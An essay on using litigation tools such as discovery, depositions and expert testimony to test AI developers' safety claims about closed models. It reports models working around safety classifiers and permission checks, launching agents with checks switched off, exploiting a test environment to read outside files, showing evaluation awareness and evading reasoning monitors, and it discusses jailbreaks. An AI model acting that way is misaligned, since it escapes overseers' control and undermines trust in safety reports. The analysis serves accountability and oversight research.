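# Using litigation procedures to challenge AI developers' safety claims about closed models

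## Safety claims about closed models and the tools of litigation

AI developers publish statements about how safe their models are, but people outside the company usually cannot see the evidence behind them. Most leading models are closed, meaning that only the developer can inspect the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does), the training data and the internal test records. Courts have long dealt with disputes in which one side holds nearly all the evidence. A judge can order a company to hand over documents, and a lawyer can question its employees under oath. These procedures, or new ones modelled on them, are one possible way to test a safety claim, which is a developer's statement that a model, a safeguard or the company's own conduct meets a stated safety standard. The tester would be an outside challenger, someone who disputes the claim and whom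 the developer neither chose nor paid.

Many safety claims appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, limits and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is typical and runs to more than 200 pages. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic upgraded both to version 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

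A reader with an ordinary account can check some of this card's claims by sending harmful requests to Fable 5.1 and counting the refusals, or by rerunning a public benchmark and comparing scores. She cannot do the same with Mythos 5.1 unless Anthropic vets her, and she has no access to the "helpful-only" variant, a version without safeguards that Anthropic used for some of the tests. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. She also cannot check the monitoring figures. Anthropic reports that during internal use the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched helper agents with permission checks switched off, all in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs). To verify that percentage, she would need the logs, the total count and some idea of how many cases the monitor misses.

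Careful reading can catch only some errors. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that carried the wrong model name, which an attentive reader might have noticed. It also corrected the effort setting reported for Fable 5's best score on one benchmark, from "max" to "high". Nobody could have found that error without the run records or a costly rerun. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula reviewed the same card in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, comparing it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were and did not evaluate the models themselves.

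### Four kinds of safety claim

The claims in a system card differ in what would refute them, and so in what a challenger would have to ask for.

A **threshold claim** is a claim that a model's dangerous capability is below a level the developer has defined. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon (its "CB-1" level), but that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one ("CB-2"). It holds this judgment "with some uncertainty". Refuting the claim would require showing that the model can replace those experts when skilled people use it without safeguards. Normally, only the developer can run that test or let someone else run it.

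Even full access to test results might not settle a dispute over a safety claim. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a trial of the newer model in which participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario. Of the 16 people given a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Yet no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have met it. A challenger would therefore need Anthropic's internal documents on how it set the threshold, as well as the scores.

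The same difficulty is sharper for AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies partly on internal measures that do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation group METR estimated in November that research inside Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He rejects Anthropic's decision that version 5.2 stays under the relevant threshold. With estimates this close to the threshold, the conclusion depends heavily on how Anthropic measures its own productivity, and Anthropic holds the raw records.

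A **safeguard claim** is a statement that a protection holds against people who try to get past it. Outsiders are better placed to challenge this kind of claim than any other, because they can attack the public product. One working jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, refutes the claim that none exists. Anthropic makes a narrower claim about Fable 5.1, that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". To refute that, a challenger would need the company's own bug reports.

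Testers without special access can attack only the whole product, and its safeguards often have several layers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness in one layer that such testers would have missed. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received unreleased variants of OpenAI's model on October 26, including one with the biological classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. On a test of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, that variant refused only 2.1% of the time, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so a member of the public running the same test on them would have seen no sign of this weakness.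 SecureBio found it because OpenAI had provided access to a variant without the classifiers.

A **behaviour claim** is a claim that the model itself does not deceive, sabotage or evade the people who operate it. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic sets out the longer argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions and built around eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Evidence against such claims would include transcripts of the model acting against instructions and results showing that the monitors miss planted sabotage. The developer holds nearly all of this evidence. Outside testers only occasionally see any of it, as when one of Anthropic's partners watched Mythos 5.1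 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it.

The evidence needed to settle a claim about a model's behaviour may not exist. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the previous model. It also reports that Astra was better than that model, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time. If he is right, a court could order OpenAI to hand over all its test records and still not learn how the model behaves when it is not being tested.

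A **compliance claim** is a claim that the company ran the tests it promised, applied the safeguards it described and released the model only after the review its policy requires. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to regularly evaluating models against catastrophic risk thresholds and publishing the findings. Dated records would refute a claim to have done so if they showed that a test finished after the release it was meant to inform, that nobody gave the required sign-off or that someone overruled the safety team by email. The challenger also has to know which version of the policy was in force, because Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between one risk report and the next. The evidence is in company files and employees' memories. Lawyers routinely obtain such evidence, so of the four kinds of claim,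 this one probably suits litigation best.

### The tools

In American civil cases, most of the relevant tools belong to discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents, data and testimony. The requesting party asks for evidence, and the producing party holds it. A lawsuit could, for example, depend on Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

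*Document requests.* The requesting party would begin by asking for the monitoring logs, the instructions given to the monitors and the emails about what to count as an incident. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, it may ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, except privileged material such as legal advice. It may also ask to test or sample things, which is a basis for requesting access to the model. A request has to be precise about versions. OpenAI (2026), for example, updated some of its alignment evaluations after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra and added results from the updated versions in an appendix. A subpoena can make the same demands of people outside the lawsuit, such as a contractor that ran the tests.

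A *deposition* is questioning under oath before trial, normally limited to seven hours per witness. The engineer who built the monitor would have to say what share of the model's work it covered and how it performed on known cases. On request, a company must also send someone prepared to answer on its behalf about listed topics, so it cannot offer a witness who knows nothing about them.

If the producing party refuses, the requesting party can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order production. Judges often want the requesting party to first make a threshold showing that the material exists and matters. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, call this a "Catch-22" because the requesting party cannot justify its request without information that only the producing party has. In the cases they studied, producing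 parties argued that general descriptions of a system were enough, that the developer's own validation studies settled the point, or that trade secrecy barred disclosure regardless of need. A published system card could give a challenger something specific to ask about, but the developer could also use it to argue that the public already knows enough.

A protective order limits who may see disclosed material and what they may do with it, and some restrict access to outside lawyers and approved experts. These limits answer much of the trade secrecy objection, and they could also keep dangerous details about weapons or jailbreaks from spreading. But an expert who finds that the 0.01% figure is wrong may be unable to tell the public.

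*Expert reports and cross-examination.* Each side can hire specialists, who must set out in writing their opinions, the data they considered and what they are paid. At an admissibility hearing before trial, the judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough to use. Cross-examination is questioning by the side that did not call the witness. A lawyer might ask Anthropic's expert how many violations he planted to test the monitor and how many it detected. A good cross-examination usually depends on getting the documents first, because the lawyer has to know what to ask.

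*Neutral experts.* A court or tribunal can also appoint its own expert, whom both parties may question, though judges rarely do this. A neutral expert could run an agreed test on the model without either side's lawyers getting access to the weights. Choosing one may be difficult, because many of the people who know these systems well have worked for a developer or hope to.

*Sanctions and adverse inference.* A judge can punish a party that disobeys a discovery order by fining it, barring its evidence or, in bad cases, deciding the suit against it. An adverse inference lets the judge or jury assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. For lost electronic records, federal courts allow this only after a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The duty to preserve evidence matters a great deal with AI because a developer may update or retire the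 model in dispute, as Cen and colleagues point out. One US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT user logs, even those that users had deleted. The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* surveys the scholarly debate about judges acting as regulators in this way.

### What sets the tools in motion

To use these tools, a challenger needs more than a doubtful system card. They need a recognised legal claim, such as negligence, fraud or breach of contract, and must plead enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, often before seeing any internal documents. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that negligence law already gives weight to voluntary AI safety standards, because American courts ask what was reasonable, not only what was customary. Their example is a 1932 decision against a tugboat operator whose boat had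 no working radio receiver, although many tugs had none. The lost cargo was worth far more than a radio. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips an inexpensive safety test could be negligent even if its competitors skip it too. But negligence also requires harm, so a challenger may be unable to sue for negligence over a false threshold claim until it hurts someone.

The challenger also needs standing, which means a sufficient legal stake in the dispute. In federal court, this requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A biosecurity researcher who thinks Anthropic has misjudged CB-2 has no such injury. An investor who bought shares because of a false statement may have one, and a state attorney general can often sue under a consumer protection statute without showing personal harm. Finally, the court must have power over the defendant, and a contract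 that requires private arbitration, where discovery is usually narrower, can keep the dispute out of court.

The confrontation right in the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution lets a criminal defendant face and question the witnesses against him, and some defendants have invoked it to demand access to software that helped to incriminate them. The right applies only in criminal prosecutions, so it does not cover someone who doubts a developer's system card. Parties to civil suits can cross-examine witnesses, but generally under ordinary court rules, and only once they have a suit. A legislature could use the confrontation right as a model for a new right to challenge safety claims.

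Using litigation procedures can mean two different proposals. One is to sue under existing law and use discovery to get the evidence. A court can compel disclosure, but it decides whether the defendant is liable to this plaintiff, and it may never need to decide whether the safety claim was true. Many cases also end early. Cen and colleagues found that where courts did compel disclosure, clear flaws in a system often led to a settlement, which can leave the public with no finding. Lawsuits are also slow compared with model releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, while a federal civil case commonly takes two years or more to reach trial.

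The other proposal is to create a new procedure that borrows from the courtroom, such as a hearing where a challenger may request records under a confidentiality order and question the developer's evaluators before a neutral panel. The hearing could address the safety claim directly, take place before release, and admit challengers who have suffered no injury. But the panel would lack a judge's power to punish a developer for refusing to hand over records. Unless a statute supplied that power or the developer bound itself by contract, it could withhold them.

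## Theory: when opposing parties bring out the truth

A lawsuit and a purpose-built hearing both rely on opposing parties to supply the evidence. Economists have studied such contests since the early 1980s, using simplified models of what self-interested people reveal and hide. In the simplest model, a company discloses nearly everything even though no court or opponent forces it to. That result requires strict conditions, most of which don't hold for closed AI models.

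### The disclosure argument

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer knows that he wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom proved that if the buyer draws sensible conclusions from whatever she hears, the salesman discloses everything relevant to her decision.

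The same reasoning applies to a developer with a safety test. Suppose the test gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10, where 10 is safest and all eleven scores are equally likely. The developer can publish the score or stay silent, and a judge has to estimate it. If silence didn't change her estimate, she would guess the average, 5, so any developer with a 6 or better would publish. But then silence would mean a score of 5 or less, which averages 2.5, so developers with a 3, 4 or 5 would publish too. That leaves 0, 1 and 2, which average 1, so a developer with a 2 would publish. The remaining scores, 0 and 1, average 0.5, so a developer with a 1 would publish as well. The judge can then infer that a silent developer scored 0. Economists call this process unravelling.

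That argument did not involve an opposing party. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) concluded in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition between parties may be unnecessary when the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts are relevant and what each party wants. An opponent matters more when the judge is naive and learns only from what someone shows her. If she initially guesses that a model's score is 5, a developer whose model scored 3 gains by saying nothing. A challenger who has the same test record and wants the opposite verdict would reveal the 3. The judge then learns the truth without having to interpret silence, because the developer reveals good scores and the challenger reveals bad ones.

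### Why a closed model breaks the argument

Unravelling stops when the judge does not know whether the developer ran the test, because silence may then come from a company with nothing to disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for how a rational judge should read silence. Applied to the test score, it becomes:

estimate after silence = [(1 − p) × 5 + p × F × L] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × F]

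Here p is the probability that the developer ran the test, F is the share of scores it would hide, and L is the average of those scores. If p is 0.5, the developer hides every score from 0 to 4, and the judge treats silence as a score of about 4.1. The judge can't tell a developer whose model scored 0 from one that never tested. If p is 0.9, the developer hides only 0, 1 and 2, and the judge treats silence as a score of about 2.2.

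People outside a company seldom know which tests it ran beyond those in the system card. A deposition could therefore help even if it only established that the company had run a test, since the judge could then treat the missing result with suspicion. Requiring developers to register tests before running them would have a similar effect. Neither would produce a result if nobody had run the test, which was the case with Idaho's Medicaid software.

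Forcing developers to disclose every result can weaken their reason to test. In the example with p at 0.5, a developer that tests and may hide a bad score can expect the judge to rate it at about 5.9 on average, against 4.1 if it does not test. If discovery exposed every score, the judge would know that a silent developer had not tested and would rate it at 5, which is also the average score of a developer that tests. Testing would then not raise the developer's expected rating. In their work on cross-examination, the legal economists Fluet and Lanzi note that the ability to hide information is often part of the reason to gather it. A disclosure rule for AI developers would therefore need either a duty to test alongside it or a judge willing to count a missing test against the company.

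Even a judge who knows that a test exists may not know how many times the developer ran it. Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few results, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer can allow for this by assuming that the unseen results are no better than the worst one she has seen, but only if she knows that there are unseen results. If a developer ran the 0-to-10 test ten times and published only the best score, that score would average more than 9, although the average across all runs is 5. Developers of closed models can repeat a test with different prompts, effort settings and model versions, and outsiders cannot count the attempts.

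Milgrom's salesman also cannot lie, because a product demonstration would expose the lie or an advertising law would punish it. If a developer whose model scored 2 could publish a 9 without anyone being able to tell, the published score would carry no information. A score on a public benchmark comes fairly close to a product demonstration because others can rerun the test, but they cannot rerun the monitoring behind Anthropic's figure for the share of monitored outputs in which its model evaded controls. Laws against false statements help only if someone might discover that a statement is false.

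Evidence can be useful even when a dishonest party could fake it. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models evidence that is easier or harder to produce depending on how the party actually behaved. A developer that tested carefully for months already has dated logs and emails about the problems it met. A developer that did not would have to invent those records and keep them consistent. This is a reason to request working records instead of a summary written for the lawsuit.

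The largest gap between the theory and disputes over closed models is in what the opponent knows. Kartik and colleagues point out that most earlier theoretical models with several parties, including Milgrom and Roberts's, assume that informed parties hold identical information. An outside challenger usually holds almost none. When the developer has a 3 and says nothing, a challenger without the test record has nothing to publish, and the naive judge stays at 5. In theory, discovery matters because it gives the challenger something to reveal. Claims about safeguards are a partial exception, since outsiders can test the public product.

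### Who should bear the burden of proof

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an adversarial procedure, in which opposing parties make their cases to an arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates for himself. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because it can effectively allocate the burden of proof, which determines who loses when neither side produces evidence.

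An example simpler than Shin's model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The developer has a 90% chance of holding proof of whether it is safe, the challenger has a 10% chance, and each shows the proof only if it helps its side. If the model is safe, the judge hears nothing 10% of the time. If it is unsafe, she hears nothing 90% of the time. She should rule against the developer when both are silent, and she will then be wrong in only 5% of all cases. An investigator with a 50% chance of finding the proof has to guess in the other half of cases and is wrong in 25% of all cases.

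American civil procedure normally puts the burden on the plaintiff. Under that rule, the judge in this example would accept the safety claim whenever both sides were silent and would be wrong in 45% of cases. Discovery reduces the error by raising the challenger's 10%. A new kind of hearing could also put the burden on the developer from the start.

Kartik and colleagues qualify Shin's result. Disclosure can be costly because lawyers must review and redact documents, and rivals may learn trade secrets. If each side expects the other's evidence to correct the judge's view anyway, it has less reason to disclose its own. Adding an opponent, even one with directly opposed interests, can then leave the judge worse off. When hiding evidence costs more than disclosing it, the effect reverses, and each side's disclosure encourages the other's. They give the example of Honda, which an American regulator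 fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report deaths and injuries. In disputes over AI safety claims, the size and likelihood of sanctions therefore matter as much as the presence of a challenger.

### Who looks for the evidence

So far, the parties have had or lacked evidence by luck. In practice someone has to search for it, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a single investigator may search badly. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model, in which a decision maker can move policy in either of two directions or keep the status quo. She cannot verify effort or evidence well enough to pay for them directly, so she pays the investigator according to the decision. Evidence for one direction cancels evidence for the other, so an investigator who finds both leaves the decision where it would be if he had found neither.

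Suppose an evaluator must report whether a model's safeguards should be looser or tighter, and earns a fee only if they change. He has a 60% chance of finding good evidence on each side he investigates. If he investigates one side, he earns the fee 60% of the time. If he investigates both, he earns it only 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), because evidence on both sides would leave the safeguards unchanged. The second search takes effort and lowers his chance of being paid. Two advocates, each rewarded only when the decision goes their way, do not have this problem. If one is searching, the other has a 24% chance of winning by searching too (0.6 × 0.4) and no chance otherwise.

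This objection applies most directly to evaluators whose income depends on the outcome, such as a contractor who hopes the developer will hire it again. A salaried inspector has no such stake but may have little reason to investigate thoroughly. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, finds that advocates work harder than a judge to acquire information, and that the judge also learns from what they fail to disclose. It works better for the judge to investigate when too much information is lost on its way from the advocates to the court.

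Adding more experts does not always lead to more searching for evidence. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) shows that a decision maker may prefer to hear one biased expert even when another, biased the opposite way, is available. Beniers and colleagues show that letting one advocate search before the other makes it cheaper to motivate them, but either slows the decision or reduces the evidence collected. A hearing in which a challenger responds to a completed safety case would have the same drawback, which is serious when developers release new versions every few months.

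The advocates also need a realistic chance of finding evidence and the money to look for it. A challenger without access to a closed model may have no chance on some questions, whatever the reward. Demougin and Deffains argue in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that individual wealth limits investigation under the adversarial system, whereas the state can control spending under the inquisitorial one. Their model concerns criminal courts, but the imbalance in resources between a university researcher and a frontier developer is at least as large.

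### The case for a neutral investigator

The legal scholar John Langbein made a well-known case for the inquisitorial approach in his 1985 article *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure*. In German civil courts the judge leads the questioning and selects the experts, while the lawyers suggest lines of inquiry and comment on the results. Langbein thought this avoided much of the distortion that arises when lawyers prepare witnesses and hire experts for their opinions. He called the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's famous praise of cross-examination "nothing more than an article of faith".

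Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, quote that remark and give it some formal support. In their model, a party submits favourable evidence and may have withheld a second, unfavourable piece. The cross-examiner chooses questions to make withholding look likely, whether or not it happened. In one numerical example, the arbitrator decides correctly 76.8% of the time without questioning and 73.7% of the time with cross-examination alone. Honest parties fail the questioning 44% of the time. Both sides also search less for evidence, the questioned party because its evidence is less likely to win and the cross-examiner because questioning can substitute for evidence of its own.

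Accuracy rises to 77.4% when the witness's own side may ask follow-up questions, known as redirect examination. Honest parties then fail about 5% of the time, but the questioning catches only 55% of dishonest ones, down from 85%. A neutral judge who could ask the same questions would extract the same information as the two lawyers together, so the benefit does not depend on partisan questioning. Direct access to the evidence would raise accuracy to 85%, a much larger gain than any form of questioning provides. In a dispute over a closed model, that favours getting the test records before putting an evaluator on the stand. A German-style judge would also need those records, but German courts have much narrower powers than American ones to order a party to hand over its files.

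Choosing between the court's expert and a party's involves a similar trade-off. *Centralized versus Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2017) finds that a judge decides more accurately with her own expert than with a party's, given the same amount of advice. But a party may pay for an expert when the judge would consider one too expensive. In a safety dispute, the court's expert might rerun the developer's main test, while a challenger's expert might spend weeks on an unusual attack that the court would not have funded.

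Which approach works better also depends on the claim. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat an adversarial court as one that weighs the most favourable evidence from each side, and an inquisitor as one who takes the average. They find that neither is always better. Suppose a model scores 8 on each of nine safety runs and 1 on the tenth. The parties would present an 8 and a 1, whose midpoint is 4.5, while the average of all ten runs is 7.3. The average is more useful for judging a claim about how often the model misbehaves. But if the developer claims that no serious jailbreak exists, the single bad run may be enough to disprove it, and a motivated opponent is more likely than an inquisitor to find that run.

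Neutral investigators also need oversight. Iossa and Palumbo find in *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision Maker* that appeals restrain a self-serving decision maker better when the parties supply the evidence than when an independent investigator does. If a safety panel grew too close to the companies it reviewed, a challenger with her own evidence could show an appeal body what the panel had ignored.

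Models like these can show what follows from a given assumption, but they cannot provide the probabilities for a real dispute. In a second example, Fluet and Lanzi change only the kind of questions available, so that answers more often suggest concealment. Cross-examination with redirect then yields 76.0% accuracy, slightly worse than no questioning. The models cannot show which example is closer to questioning an AI evaluator about missing test runs, or how suspicious real judges are of a developer's silence. Laboratory experiments can measure judges' reactions directly, and past cases show what companies had in their files when courts ordered them to search.

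## Experiments on opposing experts, cross-examination and debate

Economic models suggest that advocates search harder for evidence than neutral investigators do. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this on 104 first-year law students, who acted as attorneys in a case about a stabbing in a tavern. The students bought facts from the experimenter in five rounds and then chose which to pass on to the judge. Facts cost points, which the students believed would affect their pay, and each fact cost more than the last.

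Half the students were partisans, whose pay supposedly depended in part on winning for one party. The others had no stake in the verdict and were there to help the judge decide fairly and accurately. The experimenters controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought would favour his side. When only 25% did, partisans bought an average of 26 facts and neutral students about 20. At 50% and 75% there was no significant difference, so partisans searched harder than neutral students only when most of the evidence went against them.

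Partisans then withheld nearly all the unfavourable facts, while neutral students passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in roughly the proportions they had found. The table shows the share of favourable facts that reached the judge from each kind of pair. For pairs with matching roles, the 75% column shows the 25% case from the opposing side's perspective.

| Pair | 25% favourable when found | 50% favourable when found | 75% favourable when found |
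|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral students | about 25% | about 50% | about 75% |
| Two partisans | about 36% | about 50% | about 64% |
| One partisan and one neutral student | about 33% | about 60% | about 88% |

The arrangement in the bottom row resembles a safety hearing in which a developer argues its case, a neutral inspector reports on the tests, and nobody argues against the developer. The partisan presented all the facts that helped their side, while the neutral student presented only some of the facts that hurt it, so the evidence the judge saw was biased towards the partisan. Adding a second partisan removed that bias but made the weaker side look stronger than it was. Lind and colleagues thought this could protect a party whose early evidence was unrepresentative. If the early evidence was representative, though, the judge would underestimate the stronger case.

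Two partisans did not give the judge significantly more distinct facts than two neutral students. Both sides could buy facts from the same pool at the same prices, unlike the parties to a dispute over a closed model.

Few other experiments have compared adversarial and inquisitorial systems. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four before their own, including *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000). In a related paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), Block and Parker tested Shin's prediction that the two systems would respond differently when no decisive fact was revealed. Guerra and colleagues criticize the earlier experiments for taking the disputes as given and neglecting trial costs and settlement.

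### Experts hired by one side

Lind's partisans had instructions to favour a client, whereas expert witnesses are supposed to be impartial whoever pays them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether they are in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free workshop in exchange for paid consulting work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts believed that a state agency was reviewing a large batch of files on sexually violent offenders. The researchers led some of the 108 experts to think they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts met a real attorney and used standard instruments to score each offender's risk, all working from the same four files.

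Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts if scores follow a bell curve. Not every expert showed the bias. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) reports that experts in follow-up surveys knew such bias existed but often failed to see that they might have it themselves.

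The bias was clearer on the less standardised of the two instruments, a checklist of psychopathic traits that relies heavily on the rater's judgment. Safety evaluations also differ in how much judgment they require. Two experts counting how often a model refuses a fixed list of requests have little room to disagree. Deciding whether a model could replace a rare weapons specialist takes much more judgment, so I would expect experts' conclusions to depend more on which side hired them.

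Random assignment let Murrie and his colleagues rule out that lawyers had picked sympathetic experts. In real cases, experts also choose their side. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court in death penalty cases. Most (68%) would work for any of the three, and 20% would refuse them all. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and this group opposed the death penalty most strongly. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Similarly, the AI researchers most worried about a developer's models may refuse its money, and those least worried may accept it.

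Paying people for accuracy may not remove the bias. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) had participants play a prosecutor or a defence counsel and then predict how a court would rule. After the role ended, their predictions still favoured the side they had played, even with a substantial reward for being right.

A recent German experiment found a weaker effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous child abuse case. Each participant received a letter hiring them as an expert for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Who hired them did not significantly affect how credible they rated the allegation (p = 0.060), but it slightly affected which evidence they called most important. On a scale from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1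 (all favouring the alleged victim), those hired by the defence scored 0.19 lower than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer. Participants hired by the court did not differ significantly from either group.

German experts must rule out alternative explanations before they call a statement credible, which may explain why ratings were low in every group. The sample was also smaller than the planned 206 people, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. They asked about half the participants to compare rival explanations in a structured table, a method from intelligence analysis, but this did not significantly reduce the bias.

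A study of child witness interviews, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, suggests that experts are more likely to favour the side that hired them when the evidence is not blatantly flawed. Opposing experts might therefore agree that a developer skipped a test, but disagree about whether a borderline result crosses a safety threshold.

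Some Australian and Canadian courts try to limit partisanship by having the two sides' experts write a joint report without the lawyers. Kovera explains in *Expert Evidence* that the experts then testify together on the points they still disagree on and can question each other. In a dispute over a closed model, this would at least separate disagreements about what the records contain from disagreements about what they mean.

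### Whether questioning exposes flawed science

If a hired expert relies on a bad test, a judge might exclude it at an admissibility hearing, or a lawyer might expose it in cross-examination. Chorn and Kovera (2019) tested both safeguards, as summarised in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*. They asked 111 judges and 95 attorneys to read about an expert who had measured a litigant's intelligence. In one version, the expert used a highly reliable test (one that gives consistent results) and did not know what result to expect. In another, she used the same test but expected a particular result. In a third, the test was less reliable.

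These differences did not affect whether judges would admit the evidence or how they rated its scientific quality. Attorneys noticed the lower reliability but not the problem with the expert's expectations, and neither flaw changed whether they would try to exclude the evidence. In an earlier study, 95% of attorneys said they would try to exclude an opposing expert's testimony, whether or not the underlying research was valid, so a judge would learn little about the quality of the research from their objections.

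Chorn and Kovera then showed a simulated trial to 192 mock jurors. In some versions, the cross-examiner asked directly about the quality of the test, and where the testing was flawed, the expert conceded that her expectations could have made the result invalid. The jurors still did not distinguish good testing from bad. Their failure to distinguish tests by reliability is less striking, because even the weaker test had average reliability. But their failure to take account of the expert's expectations is a bad sign for disputes over safety evaluations, where a developer's own staff often know which result would allow a release.

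Questioning has worked better on a simpler flaw. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) describes an experiment that Austin and Kovera ran with undergraduates. Some students heard about a study with a control group (a comparison group that does not receive the treatment), and others heard about a study without one. After detailed questioning about the science, the students rated the study with a control group as more valid. Austin describes the results twice, and both accounts say that the scientific questioning helped, but they differ on what happened when the lawyer attacked only the expert's credentials. In one, students missed the flaw entirely, and in the other they noticed it but gave it less weight.

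A lawyer could use the same approach against a trial meant to measure how much a model helps amateurs plan an attack if the trial has no group working without the model. Many disputes over AI tests concern a harder question, whether a test measures what the developer says it measures. For example, a model may behave well because it can tell it is being tested. Austin reports that Kovera and colleagues varied whether a study measured what it was supposed to measure in a 1999 experiment, and found that scientifically informed questioning did not help mock jurors, who relied on mental shortcuts instead of the quality of the research.

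*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) reports a more encouraging result. Mock jurors heard one expert with strong research and one with weak research. All heard cross-examination about topics such as credentials, and half also heard questions exposing flaws in the weaker expert's research. Individual jurors who heard these extra questions more often reached the verdict that the stronger research supported. In group deliberation, jurors who already favoured the stronger expert were more persuasive when they also talked about credentials.

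The cross-examiner in that experiment attacked flawed research. A developer's lawyer would also attack a sound test that hurt the company, and Salerno and colleagues did not test whether misleading scientific questions would sway jurors. The Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) describes a smaller experiment, with 55 students, that has a similar weakness. As Austin points out, its lawyers questioned the weak expert about science and the strong one about credibility. Students who heard the questioning trusted the weak expert less, but they might have reacted the same way to a scientific attack on good research.

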